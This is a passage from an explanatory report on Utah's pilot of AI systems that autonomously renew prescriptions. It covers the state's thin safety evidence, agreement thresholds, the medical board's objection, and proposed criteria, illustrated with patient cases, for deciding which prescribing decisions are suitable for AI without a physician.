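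About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It also had no robust evidence of benefit. The absence of incidents is less reassuring when the number of patients is small. If none of 250 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2%. If none of 1,250 is, the rate could still be as high as 0.24%, which would mean 240 people seriously harmed in 100,000 renewals.

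A pass mark for agreement between the system and physicians has the same weakness. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, to reach more than 98% agreement in its first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% agreement would be too low, as would its 97% after second opinions. Doctronic's draft agreement lists agreement with physicians among its benchmarks but gives no pass mark.

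### The medical board's objection

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment, and that without one patients "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

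The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that a physician was still approving every renewal, which addressed the complaint about phase one but not about later phases. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

The state's better argument is that ordinary renewals are not very careful either. Its memorandum describes how covering clinicians approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review, and how pharmacists can supply emergency refills from dispensing records alone. About 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and some of them would run out of tablets without an AI renewal. A system that goes through eight sets of questions every time may well be more thorough than a tired doctor with 60 requests to clear.

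The same memorandum concedes that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. Whether a dose is still right depends on how a patient's kidneys and blood pressure have changed. The state still chose to encourage, not require, patients to share their records, because a requirement would exclude many people without a regular doctor. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, it proposed questions about bleeding and painkillers before each refill, a physician visit at about 90 days and a physician's review twice a year after that, with up-to-date blood tests. The question about painkillers might have revealed that Mrs Hall was taking ibuprofen.

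The board's worry about outdated treatment is harder to deal with. The system can renew a medicine or refer the patient, but it cannot stop a medicine. It also considers one prescription at a time. Such a system could renew both Mrs Hall's amlodipine and her furosemide for years without anyone noticing the likely prescribing cascade. A renewal request is one of the few regular occasions to ask whether an older person still needs a medicine. Automation could waste that chance, or use it better by sending anyone who takes many medicines for a full review.

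The programme is also growing. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar, considers most of Doctronic's medicines low risk. But she warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to much wider use. Utah has since authorised Nolla Health's system to diagnose mild acne and treat it with creams, and Expect Fitness to provide physiotherapy exercises. Doctronic hopes to add medicines to its list, and its co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would reduce the number of overcautious referrals from 87, but would probably raise the number of doubtful renewals above 22.

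### Which decisions are suitable?

Utah's rule is to be less willing to test a use of AI when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo. This rule is sensible but incomplete, because it doesn't consider whether anyone would notice the harm or whether the right decision depends on the patient's wishes. The evidence on treatment decisions suggests five criteria, and the use of AI in the insulin study meets all of them fairly well.

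They give very different answers for two patients. One is an invented 50-year-old man who asks for more lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor. It has controlled his blood pressure for three years, he measures his pressure at home, and a recent kidney test was normal. The other is Mrs Hall, for whom an AI system recommended stopping apixaban.

| Criterion | Renewing his lisinopril | Stopping her apixaban |
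|---|---|---|
| A mistake can be reversed | Usually: a doctor can change the drug within weeks | No: a stroke could disable her for good |
| The task is narrow | One drug, one disease, and a choice between renewing and referring | Depends on her falls, weight, kidneys, ulcer and ibuprofen |
| Success can be measured | His blood pressure and kidney tests | No test shows that stopping was right |
| Preferences matter little | He wants to continue, and the alternatives are similar | Depends on how she weighs a stroke against a bleed |
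| Problems show up quickly | Home readings within days, a blood test within weeks | A stroke might come years later, or never |

His renewal is a reasonable candidate for autonomous action if the system has the readings and the kidney test. Without them, the renewal fails the measurement and monitoring criteria. The decision about Mrs Hall's apixaban fails every criterion, and a more accurate model would barely change that.

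The criteria apply to the patient as well as the drug. Mrs Hall takes ramipril, which is in the same class as lisinopril, but her blood pressure drops to 94 when she stands. Renewing it without a doctor would be a mistake, even though ramipril is on Utah's list. A list of approved medicines therefore also needs rules for excluding patients. Utah could require a physician's involvement for anyone who has fallen in the past year or takes ten or more regular medicines, in line with NICE's criteria for a full review.

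Stopping a medicine is not always as unsuitable for AI alone as it is with apixaban. Once Mrs Hall and her GP have agreed that she will come off zopiclone, a system could run the taper. It could ask how she slept, hold the dose steady after several bad nights, and call the pharmacist if she became confused or fell. Like the insulin protocol, the taper would involve one drug, small steps, frequent feedback and limits set in advance. Mrs Hall and her GP would still have made the decision that depended on her fears and history.

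A decision that meets the criteria is suitable for a trial, but someone still has to show that a particular system makes it well. Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, adds that the system must detect when a case is beyond its competence, and that the law must be clear about who is liable for mistakes. Utah could test the central claim of the JAMA essay directly. For medicines that have passed phase one, it could randomly assign renewals to go out with or without a physician's approval, then compare missed doses, side effects and hospital admissions. The planned phases run one after another, so a change in patients or in the software could be mistaken for an effect of removing the physician.
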